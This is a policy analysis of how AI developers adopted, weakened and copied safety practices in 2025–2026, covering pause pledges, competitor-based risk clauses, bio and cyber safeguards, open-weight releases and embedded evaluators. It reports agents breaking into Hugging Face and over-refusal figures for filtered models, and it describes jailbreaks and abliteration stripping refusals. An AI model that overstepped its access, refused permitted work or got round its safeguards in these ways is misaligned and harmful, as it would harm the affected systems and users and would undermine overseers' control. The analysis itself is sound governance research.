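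OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, but the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 percent, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons to say little about its security. Still, the study avoids one problem with the SaferAI scores, where a company can do badly simply by promising less than its peers. All sixteen companies had made the same promises, so the differences reflect what they did or disclosed afterwards.

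### How commitments weaken

A practice can also disappear after a company has adopted it, often through small changes in wording that can be found only by comparing successive versions.

| Company | Earlier commitment | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside testers will test its safeguards (February 2025 draft) | xAI "may" give outside testers unredacted copies of its publications (August 2025) |
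| Google DeepMind | Example of a threshold for AI research ability: doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress (February 2025) | "Substantially accelerating" progress, with no figure (September 2025) |
| Google DeepMind | Names the councils that oversee risk (February 2025) | "Appropriate governance function" (September 2025) |

xAI's timing was especially awkward. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. According to SaferAI, Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, and the final framework, published the next month, no longer contained them. The order of events doesn't prove why xAI removed the thresholds, but xAI gave no explanation that would rule out the obvious suspicion. SaferAI recommends that companies publish a log of changes with reasons, because outsiders otherwise can't distinguish a correction from a retreat.

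A framework can become weaker in one respect and stronger in another. The Future of Life Institute credits Google DeepMind with extending its framework to manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company. An evaluator who recorded only "weakened" or "strengthened" for the whole document would miss any changes in the other direction.

The institute's most serious finding on withdrawal is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, the four highest-ranked companies in its index, have all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the panel, said that companies are now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His statement goes further than the policy texts, in which the companies mostly give themselves more discretion without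 announcing that they will use it. But the pledges were valuable because they took that discretion away.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's revision is the best documented of these withdrawals and the most important for the race to the top, because other companies had modelled their frameworks on its policy. Anthropic wrote in an earlier version that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* quotes the new version, under which Anthropic will delay a model as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Because rivals are so close behind, that condition could end a delay quickly or prevent one from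 starting.

The new policy also separates protections Anthropic will maintain whatever its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry. According to GovAI, the first group includes the existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. Security strong enough to stop a state from stealing model weights, which Anthropic had previously committed to for more capable models, is now only a recommendation. The policy specifies protections for the next capability level instead of the next two. Earlier versions listed cyber operations as under assessment, but Anthropic removed any mention of them two months before its Mythos Preview model showed a large jump in hacking ability.

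Anthropic did not switch off any safeguard already in place, so its bioweapons filter has no end date in a record of adoption. Its promise to pause has an end date of February 2026. The policy has continued to change, and Anthropic last updated its policy page on 26 May 2026, so anyone coding its current commitments should start from that page.

#### The company's reasons

The first of Anthropic's three main reasons was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but uncertain evidence made a weak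 case for action.

Governments had also moved more slowly than the company expected, and it thought it might be unable to achieve some of the protections for higher levels alone. It could have defined those protections loosely enough to comply easily, but said this would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

GovAI's analysis of the policy adds an argument about competition. Anthropic believes that if it paused while others continued, less careful developers would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because that could require very expensive protections or a pause.

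#### The critics' reply

Much of the criticism was about trust. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He accepted that people could easily have got the impression of a binding promise. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of the post replied that Anthropic employees had never described the policy to him as conditional on what rivals did, and that it was clearly written as unconditional.

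The text's history gives both sides some support. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting the government. Readers of that version had good reason to see the promise as firm. In October 2024, Anthropic broadened the exception to cover cases where any other developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. The commitment was conditional from then on, but GovAI notes that the condition was in a footnote.

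Others objected to the argument from competition. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that AI companies had created the race themselves by resisting regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their promises into law. GovAI argues more mildly that if no company can act safely alone, then by Anthropic's own logic it should be campaigning harder for rules that bind everyone. Amodei's later call for mandatory testing partly answers this.

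The change removed a useful signal, because a pause by Anthropic would have given governments and rivals strong evidence that it considered the danger real. A report that calls the risk unacceptable and then explains why the company is going ahead anyway will not have the same effect. But GovAI already thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause, and it concluded that openly dropping the promise to pause was better than keeping it and then using the exception. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticized the loss of firm commitments more harshly but agreed that admitting the loss was more honest than quietly breaking the commitments.

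The main harm to the race to the top depends on what other companies do next. The Future of Life Institute quotes a reviewer who thinks the retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". The dates make that hard to establish, since several of the other retreats came first. xAI and Google DeepMind had loosened their wording in 2025, and OpenAI had already made some of its requirements depend on its competitors.

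### Measuring risk against a competitor

That dependence on competitors is now common. Companies often assess marginal risk, which is how much risk a model adds compared with a baseline, such as a world without AI models or the models available in 2023. But *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six companies had frameworks that explicitly or implicitly used their competitors' models as a baseline. If a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker protections, the company can argue that weakening its own protections would add little risk.

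The wording varies a great deal:

- Anthropic said it "might decide to lower" its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to act.
- OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a rival lacks comparable ones and that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must announce the adjustment and remain more protective than the rival.
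- Google DeepMind may lower its security levels if a model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security.
- Meta counts a model as crossing its critical threshold only if a catastrophe would not happen without "this particular model".
- Microsoft and Amazon compare their models with the tools already available, which may include competitors' models.

These clauses appeared quickly. Anthropic broadened its exception in October 2024, and the other five companies had published their own versions by April 2025, six months later. By comparison, the median follower took 17 months to publish a framework. The comparison is loose because four of the five clauses arrived with the rush of frameworks before the Paris summit, and there is no evidence that the companies copied Anthropic. Still, it suggests that exceptions can spread along with the commitments they weaken.

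Even the dates of these clauses depend on how the clauses are defined. Williams and colleagues date Google DeepMind's clause to February 2025, when its framework said that adopting certain measures might depend on whether others did the same. SaferAI dates it to the September version, which, in its reading, lets the company justify a deployment by comparing its risk with a competitor's.

#### How one developer lowers the standard

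Suppose five developers have models that could help someone make a biological weapon. Four have filters, and the fifth releases its model without one. One of the four then reasons that removing its own filter would change little, because attackers already have an unfiltered model. The other three can make the same argument, and soon all five models are unfiltered, although only one company ever wanted to do without a filter. This is hard to undo, because a company that restores its filter can point to little benefit while attackers still have four other unfiltered models.

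OpenAI's conditions would slow this process but might not stop it. A company that must stay more protective than its weakest rival can still weaken its protections considerably if that rival has almost none.

A slower decline can happen even if no developer is reckless. Suppose each of five companies relaxes its safeguards once, raising the total risk by 5 percent, an increase it considers too small to matter. Together, they raise the total risk by about 28 percent. If they all do it again, the total risk will be about 63 percent higher than at the start.

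These clauses are more dangerous because capabilities spread quickly. If an open-weight developer catches up within months and releases its model without safeguards, the leader could lose its reason for keeping its own safeguards soon after introducing them. The clauses also explicitly permit careful developers to match the most reckless one, as careful developers do in Polborn's weakest-link model.

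#### Whether the comparison holds up

To use such a clause properly, a company has to show that the rival's model is as dangerous as its own, that the rival's protections are weaker, and that weakening its own would not meaningfully increase the total risk. Companies struggle to judge how dangerous even their own models are. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections as a precaution because it was unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. It would know far less about a rival's model. Rivals may also keep their protections secret, so a company could easily underestimate them.

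For the last step to hold in the bioweapons case, Williams and colleagues say that attackers would have to know about the unprotected model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using two models together. Each condition can fail. An attacker may know only the famous models or lack the skill to run an open-weight one, and two models with different strengths may provide more help than either alone.

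The argument is much weaker for accidents and loss of control, because each careless company adds a risk of its own. If one unsafe model has a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, adding a second model with the same, independent risk raises the chance that at least one escapes to about 2 percent.

#### When a comparison is reasonable

Comparing safeguards with those of rivals makes the most sense for protecting model weights. If anyone can download an equally capable model, a thief gains little by stealing a closed one, and expensive security would prevent little misuse. Williams and colleagues think the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to allow this comparison with open models for security, but they find it less clear whether the same applies to other protections. The case for the comparison is strong because the download is public and permanent, so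 the company doesn't have to guess what its rival is doing.

Before relaxing a safeguard against misuse, a company would need good evidence that attackers already have equivalent help and can use it. Even then, it makes sense to relax only the safeguard that has become pointless, announce the change and state what would reverse it. Companies legitimately worry about falling behind. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body cited by SaferAI, argues that fixed thresholds could put careful developers at a disadvantage if others take fewer precautions. But this argument is about a company's competitive position and doesn't show that relaxing a safeguard is harmless.

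In its 2026 policy, Anthropic promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's protections if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and the cost is similar. GovAI wants other companies to make the same promise. If they did, the developer with the most effective protections would set the standard wherever its methods were affordable. Anthropic's promise will be easiest to check when a rival publishes a better safeguard, because observers can then measure how long Anthropic takes to adopt it.

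## Comparing the two speeds for the same danger

The ratio of the adoption lag for safety frameworks to the capability lag for hacking is not very meaningful, because most of a framework has nothing to do with hacking. A fairer comparison is between when one follower's model could first do a particular harm and when that follower put in force a safeguard meant to prevent it. Public records allow a rough version of this comparison for hacking, for biological weapons, and for the staged release of models that are unusually good at hacking.

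### Help with hacking from GLM-5.2

Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI found the model's cyber skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released on 5 February, so the capability lag was 4.3 months.

SaferAI tested whether the model's safeguards had kept pace. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, which relies on TechCrunch's reporting, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or in dual-use biology, meaning research that could help either medicine or a weapons programme. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it.

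CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 30 requests that each stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added a public jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building an exploit for a browser flaw, without an openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

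The two evaluations are consistent if SaferAI's tasks looked more like ordinary security work than like open requests for help with a crime. In that case, "refused none" is accurate only for those tasks, not for the model in general. The exploit tasks matter more for measuring exposure, because an attacker has no reason to state a bad purpose.

On Z.ai's own service, the follower's safeguard dates from 14 August 2026, when the company launched GLM-5.3. The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports that Z.ai had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. The exposure window on the service was therefore about two months. If Anthropic's safeguards were running when it released Opus 4.6, the adoption lag was 6.3 months and the lag ratio was about 1.5.

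The choice of leading model affects the ratio of the two lags but not the window between them. On AISI's cyber ranges, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months earlier. Measuring from Opus 4.5 lengthens both lags by the same amount, so the ratio falls to about 1.3 and the window stays at two months.

The date when Z.ai's service first had protection is less certain. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so its tests did not cover any filters that Z.ai may have applied to customers' requests. If Z.ai was already filtering in June, its service was unprotected for less than two months, or not at all.

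The result also depends on where the dangerous level lies. If a model becomes dangerous only when it reaches the skill of Claude Mythos Preview, GLM-5.2 never reached that level and had no exposure window. But AISI's cost figures are a reason to take the lower level seriously, because an attacker with a weaker model can afford many more attempts. One long simulated attack cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

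### Why downloaded copies have no adoption lag

The two-month window applies only to Z.ai's service. Anyone who downloaded GLM-5.2 in June still has it, and nothing Z.ai did in August changed those copies.

As with any open-weight release, Z.ai can't filter or monitor what people do with those copies. AISI adds that a developer can't fix weaknesses discovered later.

Closed models rely heavily on these outside protections. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a November test of how models handle safe and harmful hacking requests, recorded 5,614 refusals by closed models. Of these, 5,586 (99.5 percent) came from the provider's content filters or from the provider passing the request to a different model, and only 28 came from the models themselves.

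That figure may exaggerate the dependence, since a filter that blocks a request at once gives the model no chance to refuse. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 863 of 865 refusals were immediate. But Claude Opus 4.8 used an average of almost 247,000 tokens before a filter stopped it, so it could have refused earlier and didn't. Most of its protection against hacking requests runs on the provider's servers, so someone who stole its weights would get the model without that protection, and an open-weight model lacks it from the start.

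The main safeguard that comes with the weights is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests but is often easy to bypass or remove. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but complied after a few repeated attempts. People who have the weights can also use abliteration, which alters the model to remove its refusals. Kumari reports that Anthropic used this technique to weaken GLM-5.3's refusals while preserving most of its normal abilities. CAISI gives the same warning about open-weight models in general.

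| Safeguard | On the developer's own service | On downloaded copies |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers on requests and answers | Yes | Only if the user chooses to run them |
| Monitoring and banning users | Yes | No |
| Access for vetted users only | Yes | No, once the weights are public |
| Refusal training | Yes | Yes, but users can remove it |
| Leaving dangerous material out of the training data | Yes | Yes |
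| Repairing or withdrawing the model | Yes | No |

Safeguards that need control over access can never be added to a model once it has been downloaded, so there is no adoption lag to measure. Recording a very long lag, or a follower that has not adopted yet, implies that waiting might help. It is better to record each open-weight release separately from the developer's own service. Z.ai then has a two-month window for its service and an unlimited one for GLM-5.2's weights.

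A developer can still stop the problem from growing by keeping its next model closed or by making its next open model less dangerous. Exposure then stays at the level of the last open release while the frontier moves on. That would be a real gain if the most serious harms require a more capable model than GLM-5.2.

Other companies are trying to add protection outside the model itself. The Next Web reports that Mistral released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that screens text and images against rules written in plain language. A business that runs an open model for its customers can use a tool like this to stop them from misusing the model, but the tool can't stop an attacker who runs the model without it.

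### Safeguards against biological weapons

The leading closed developers adopted stronger safeguards against biological misuse within months of each other. Anthropic was first, in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections as a precaution. OpenAI followed in July 2025. *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a test of how models refuse dangerous biological requests, reports that Google DeepMind deployed precautionary protections with Gemini 3 Pro. Google released that model in November 2025, so it had adopted the protections by then.

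| Developer | Stronger biological safeguards | Adoption lag | The developer's own view of its models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025 | Leader | Could not rule out that Opus 4 was dangerous |
| OpenAI | July 2025 | 2 months | Treats recent models as having "High" biological capability |
| Google DeepMind | By November 2025 | At most 6 months | Gemini 3 Pro reached an alert threshold but not the critical level |

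These lags are far shorter than the 17-month median for publishing a safety framework, even though a classifier takes more engineering than a document. But the three companies in the table had already published frameworks, which gave them a reason to have safeguards ready. They are also three of the richest developers, so their lags are weak evidence of how quickly a smaller company could add similar safeguards.

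xAI and Meta are harder to place. The Future of Life Institute dates the version of Meta's framework in force in late 2025 to 14 July that year, and xAI's to 20 August. Both companies' frameworks cover biological weapons, but a framework's date doesn't show when a filter began to screen requests. Their adoption lag for this safeguard is therefore unknown, which is different from saying that it is long. Meta would also need separate entries for its closed models and for open ones such as Muse Glimmer, since only the closed ones can sit behind a filter that Meta controls.

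The capability dates are a bigger problem. Anthropic and OpenAI each decided for themselves when their models might be dangerous, then applied the safeguard to those models. If we use a company's own decision as the date it reached the capability, that date will always match the safeguard date, and the exposure window will be zero even if the company recognised the danger six months late.

An independent estimate has to assume something about how far apart the companies were:

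- If OpenAI already had a model as capable in biology as Opus 4 in May 2025, its capability lag was zero and its exposure window was two months.
- If it trailed by 0.8 months, as it did in reaching Gemini 3 Pro's score on Epoch's general index later that year, the window was 1.2 months.
- If OpenAI was ahead of Anthropic in biology, its window began before May and lasted longer than two months.

For Google, the general index gives a capability lag of 3.4 months behind GPT-5. With that lag as a stand-in, Google's window was at most 2.6 months. By Google's own assessment there was no window, because it judged both Gemini 3 Pro and the later Gemini 3.1 Pro to be below the level that requires stronger protections. None of these figures measures biological skill, but any plausible window for these two companies is a matter of months.

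The safeguards have also lasted, unlike the pledges to pause. In December 2025, OpenAI still applied its biological protections to GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model that few people would use for biology. In July 2026, *BioTIER* reported that Anthropic had given Claude Opus 4.8 protections equivalent to those the company introduced in 2025, because the model could plausibly help people with basic technical training pursue known biological weapons. Anthropic judged that the model did not cross its next threshold, which concerns help for experts and new kinds of weapon.

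#### The open-weight exception

Three careful companies are not enough to prevent a danger when an attacker needs only one unprotected model. CAISI rated GLM-5.2's overall capabilities as equal to those of the six-month-old GPT-5.2, and OpenAI treats the coding version of GPT-5.2 as highly capable in biology. If overall ability is a fair guide to ability in biology, an open-weight model reached that level within six months, with weaker refusals and no way to filter requests sent to downloaded copies.

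The capability lag from Anthropic's first safeguard in May 2025 to an open-weight model was at most 13 months, and possibly less, because an earlier open model could have passed the same point. The exposure window began by June 2026 and has no end.

CAISI's biological test can't show how serious this exposure is because it didn't assess accuracy. SaferAI's tests are better evidence of skill, and they place the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in biology. *BioTIER* also points out that most refusal tests don't separate questions that could contribute to a catastrophe from ordinary research or harmless knowledge. A model that answers many sensitive questions may therefore be dangerous or just more useful to biologists.

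Testing for biological danger can spread even where filters can't. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares the Beam model with twelve open models on tests that include virology and human pathogens, with three attempts at each question. Beam's developer concluded that the model has a "Limited" effect on the risk of biological weapons, and reports that outside evaluations supported this where they applied. But the comparison group includes GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. If Beam only matches those models, it adds little to what attackers can already download, though it could still be dangerous.

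### Staged release of models that are good at hacking

Staged release is a better example of a race to the top. A developer gives a powerful model to selected organisations before, or instead of, the general public, so that defenders can find and fix flaws before attackers have the same tool. When Anthropic finished Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it limited access through a scheme called Project Glasswing. Within six months, three other developers had restricted access to a leading model in some way.

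| Model | First access | Months after Mythos Preview | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0 | Selected organisations |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | About 4 | Launch partners, then anyone from 28 August |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | About 5 | Selected organisations, then the public with limits on hacking requests |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 | 5–6 | Restricted at first |

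The entry for Gemini 4 Argon, based on a report by Business Today, is the weakest. It counts as an adoption only if Google restricted the model because of what it could do. A company may also limit a new model because it is short of computing power or wants to try the model on a few customers first.

#### OpenAI's lag depends on what counts

OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which had hacking skills comparable to Mythos Preview's, within weeks of that model, so the capability lag was less than a month. If the safety practice is restricting a whole model at launch, OpenAI first adopted it with Astra, an adoption lag of about five months. The lag ratio is therefore above 5, and the exposure window is more than four months.

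But GPT-5.5 had protections during that time. *BioTIER* notes that OpenAI treated it as highly capable in cybersecurity and added safeguards around finding software flaws. If any serious barrier between the public and those skills counts as the practice, OpenAI had one from the start and its window was zero.

The second definition is better for measuring exposure, because a filter that blocks harmful requests may protect the public just as well as a restricted launch. The first tracks a specific practice, which makes it better for studying imitation, but even then it is uncertain which company acted first. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that by August both Anthropic and OpenAI required organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting software. If OpenAI introduced registration before April, it led on that part of the practice.

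#### Two weeks at Z.ai

Z.ai's entry is the most surprising because open-weight developers don't usually delay releases. The Standard confirms that the company planned the two-week delay to complete its safety work. Z.ai shared the model with a small group of partners first and promised to limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users. It described the plan in language similar to Project Glasswing's.

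KIberblick, a German technology site, reports that Z.ai had not expected GLM-5.3 to become so good at finding flaws. According to Z.ai's documentation, this skill grew faster than planned, with the largest gains in the later stages of an attack. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent on a test of building exploits, compared with 24.4 percent for GLM-5.2. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations can use, scored 78.0 percent in Z.ai's published results.

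On some exploit tests, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview about four months later. Z.ai also adopted staged release about four months after Anthropic did. On 14 August, the lag ratio was therefore close to 1 and the exposure window close to zero, which is what a race to the top should produce.

The result lasted for two weeks. Z.ai put the weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 28 August. According to Axios, it had already acknowledged that it would then be unable to control how people modified or used the model. The limits on sensitive functions can hold on Z.ai's service, but the version Anthropic tested could build working exploits. Hardware remains an obstacle. KIberblick puts the minimum requirement at 217 gigabytes, far more than a home computer has, although an organised group could rent the machines.

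For an open-weight model, a delay like this is better understood as a longer capability lag than as a safeguard, because the public gets the capability two weeks later and then keeps it. AISI found that open models trailed by four to seven months in hacking, so two more weeks give defenders roughly a tenth more time. That is useful if the partners use it to fix flaws in widely used software, but the effect is much smaller than that of Anthropic's restriction, which had no fixed end.

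A record of adoption would be more accurate if it included how long each restriction lasted and whether the public eventually got the full capability. Without those details, the two companies' practices could easily look the same, because they share a name and a stated purpose.

### What open models offer defenders

Supporters of open weights object that all this counts the harm from an unprotected model and ignores the good it does. Their best example is from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate after the guardrails on leading American models blocked its requests for help. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more.

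*CyberDualEval* suggests that this was not just bad luck. In one of its settings, Claude Opus 5.5 complied with only 37.6 percent of the safe requests but completed 78.1 percent of the tasks it accepted, so its filters were holding back a very capable assistant. The three open-weight models in the test did better than the closed models on safe requests in that setting. They also had the highest scores on threatening requests, between 59.3 and 63.6 percent, because the lack of filtering that helps defenders also helps attackers.

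Open-weight models also have benefits outside security. AISI says organisations can run them privately, adapt them to particular tasks and depend on them without the risk that a provider will change or retire them. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, requires access to the weights, so a world with only closed models would have less research aimed at making all models safer.

Closed models do not prevent all misuse either. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Counting every closed model as protected would therefore underestimate exposure. But xAI and Google can fix their models after such a discovery, which can end the exposure.

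Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks Delangue's claim about defence is overstated. He argues that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. His argument is persuasive for hospitals and other organisations that are slow to update their systems, but less so for companies such as Hugging Face, which have skilled staff and were held back more by the lack of a model that would comply with their requests.

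Hugging Face's difficulty shows that restricted access can fail defenders, but it doesn't show that everyone needs the weights. A closed provider could have solved the same problem by verifying Hugging Face quickly and switching off the filters for it. Z.ai argues that this approach lets a few large companies decide who gets to defend themselves, and that small security teams and volunteer maintainers of open-source software will get access last. How strong that argument is depends on how widely and how fast the closed developers grant access. This can be measured like the other lags, by counting the months between a model's launch and the day an ordinary hospital or software project can use it for defence.

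Some researchers want to manage the risks of open weights without giving up openness. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Stephen Casper argued that safety researchers have methods that can meaningfully reduce the risks and need to step up their work on these methods. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiered release, with a model's openness determined by careful risk assessment and demonstrated safety. Under this scheme, a developer might publish the weights of most models and withhold only the weights of models that could do serious harm.

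Z.ai's delay was a step toward a tiered scheme, in which the results of its assessments would determine whether it released the weights at all. But the company announced roughly when it would release them before it had finished those assessments.

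## Finding out why a lab adopted a practice

The dates fit two explanations for Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3. Z.ai may have been imitating Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which came four months earlier. Or the model's unexpected skill at hacking might have led Z.ai to hold back the weights even if Anthropic had never restricted anything.

The race-to-the-top claim is that followers adopt a practice earlier than they would have without the leader. If Z.ai would have delayed its model anyway, the four-month figure for the adoption lag is still correct, but Anthropic had no part in Z.ai's decision.

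### Competing explanations

In November 2026, Amodei wrote that rivals take more interest in a practice "almost without fail" once a few recruits have named it as their reason for choosing Anthropic. He thinks people underestimate this pressure because it is spread across many separate decisions.

That makes the claim hard to test. Pressure from recruits is evidence for the race to the top if Anthropic's example created the pressure, but it is a rival explanation if researchers already wanted the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that someone who wants a job at Anthropic has a reason to praise whatever Anthropic is known for. Rivals may then overestimate how much candidates care about the practice. Rivals might still copy it, but what candidates say is weak evidence of what they want.

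Each explanation predicts a somewhat different pattern:

| Explanation | What we would expect to see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Followers adopt soon after the leader, in similar terms, with no deadline near | The follower was already preparing the practice |
| Customer demand | Companies that sell to businesses adopt first and advertise it | The practice protects only third parties |
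| Recruitment | Companies that hire the same researchers adopt first | Companies that hire elsewhere are just as quick |
| Public criticism | The criticised company adopts within weeks | Companies that nobody criticised adopt at the same time |
| Summit pledge | Signatories adopt just before the deadline | Non-signatories adopt at the same time |
| Coming law | Companies under the law adopt just before it applies | Companies outside its reach adopt too |
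| Shared new danger | Each company adopts when its own model becomes dangerous | Companies with much weaker models adopt at the same time |

A company can adopt a practice for several reasons at once, and it may not separate them when it explains the decision. Few companies want to say they copied a competitor, so a statement that credits a rival is more believable than one that credits the company's own principles.

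The first lab to adopt a practice is also informative because it had no other lab to imitate. Anthropic wrote the first safety framework, and OpenAI was the first in its group to publish a whistleblowing policy, so something other than imitation can lead a lab to adopt a practice. The same factor may also have influenced the labs that followed.

### Why companies published frameworks

Among the frameworks, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's are the best evidence of imitation. OpenAI's came out three months after Anthropic's policy, and Google DeepMind's came out eight months after it. No law required either document, and both share the if-then structure of Anthropic's policy.

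The timing and similar structure aren't conclusive. Three months is a short time for a large company to write such a policy, so OpenAI may have started before Anthropic published. The White House had also been collecting promises on testing and security from AI companies since 2023. The similar structure could have come from outside researchers whom all three companies consulted.

The summit deadline explains the timing much better than Anthropic's example does for Meta and the other companies that published in February 2025. Eleven companies followed Anthropic within 18 months, six of them in the month of the Paris summit. If each had picked one of those 18 months at random, the chance of six or more landing in that month would be about 1 in 100,000. No signatory is known to have published a first framework since March 2025, but if Anthropic's example had been steadily persuading companies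 to publish, a few more should have done so since then. G42 and Naver signed the pledge and published frameworks, even though they probably compete very little with Anthropic for staff or customers.

Anthropic may have influenced the pledge itself, since it asked companies for a kind of document that Anthropic already had. If so, Meta followed Anthropic's example in what it wrote, but published when it did because of the deadline. That would still be a success for Anthropic as the leader, but the persuasion came from governments, and eight of the 19 followers still did not publish.

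Law is a more likely cause of later revisions. The Future of Life Institute noted a burst of framework updates as American and European legal deadlines approached. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's law and also kept its Responsible Scaling Policy, which gives outsiders an unusual way to separate legal motives from others. A promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy is unlikely to be there because of the law. Outsiders can't make this comparison when a company has just one document.

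### The embedded-evaluator pledges

A more direct case began on 12 September 2026, when Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. He wrote that the evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training process as well as its finished models. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

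Altman pledged the same for OpenAI that day, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. No law or deadline required it. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, also supported Amodei's plan, but only Altman made a matching commitment.

Imitation is easily the best explanation for OpenAI's pledge to let outsiders in, because Altman made it within hours of Amodei's and in almost the same words. OpenAI also had its own reasons to let outsiders in. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and METR investigated the attack. Two weeks after the attack, METR also set out what access outside investigators might need after such incidents, so the idea was already in circulation. But these events don't explain the pledge's timing or wording.

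#### What the companies did next

On 29 September, Anthropic and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement whose signatories promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October, 33 days after the September pledge, that a METR team had begun work. It cites both the pledge and the accord.

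OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November, 65 days after Altman's promise (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The adoption lag was therefore zero days for the pledge and about one month for the first programme, but the two programmes differ in important ways.

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six METR employees | Four organisations, including six people from Apollo |
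| Length | Ongoing, under the pledge | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have | Chosen separately for each assessment |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No internal Slack; OpenAI must approve staff contacts |
| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

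The details for Anthropic come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. It also reports that METR can challenge redactions in public. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo also can't publish what it learns from those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo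 can establish it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a useful six-week, on-site review of one set of OpenAI's alignment tests. An evaluator can count OpenAI as an adopter if the practice is defined as any outside team working inside the company. But Altman's pledge defines it as ongoing, employee-like access, which OpenAI has not yet adopted.

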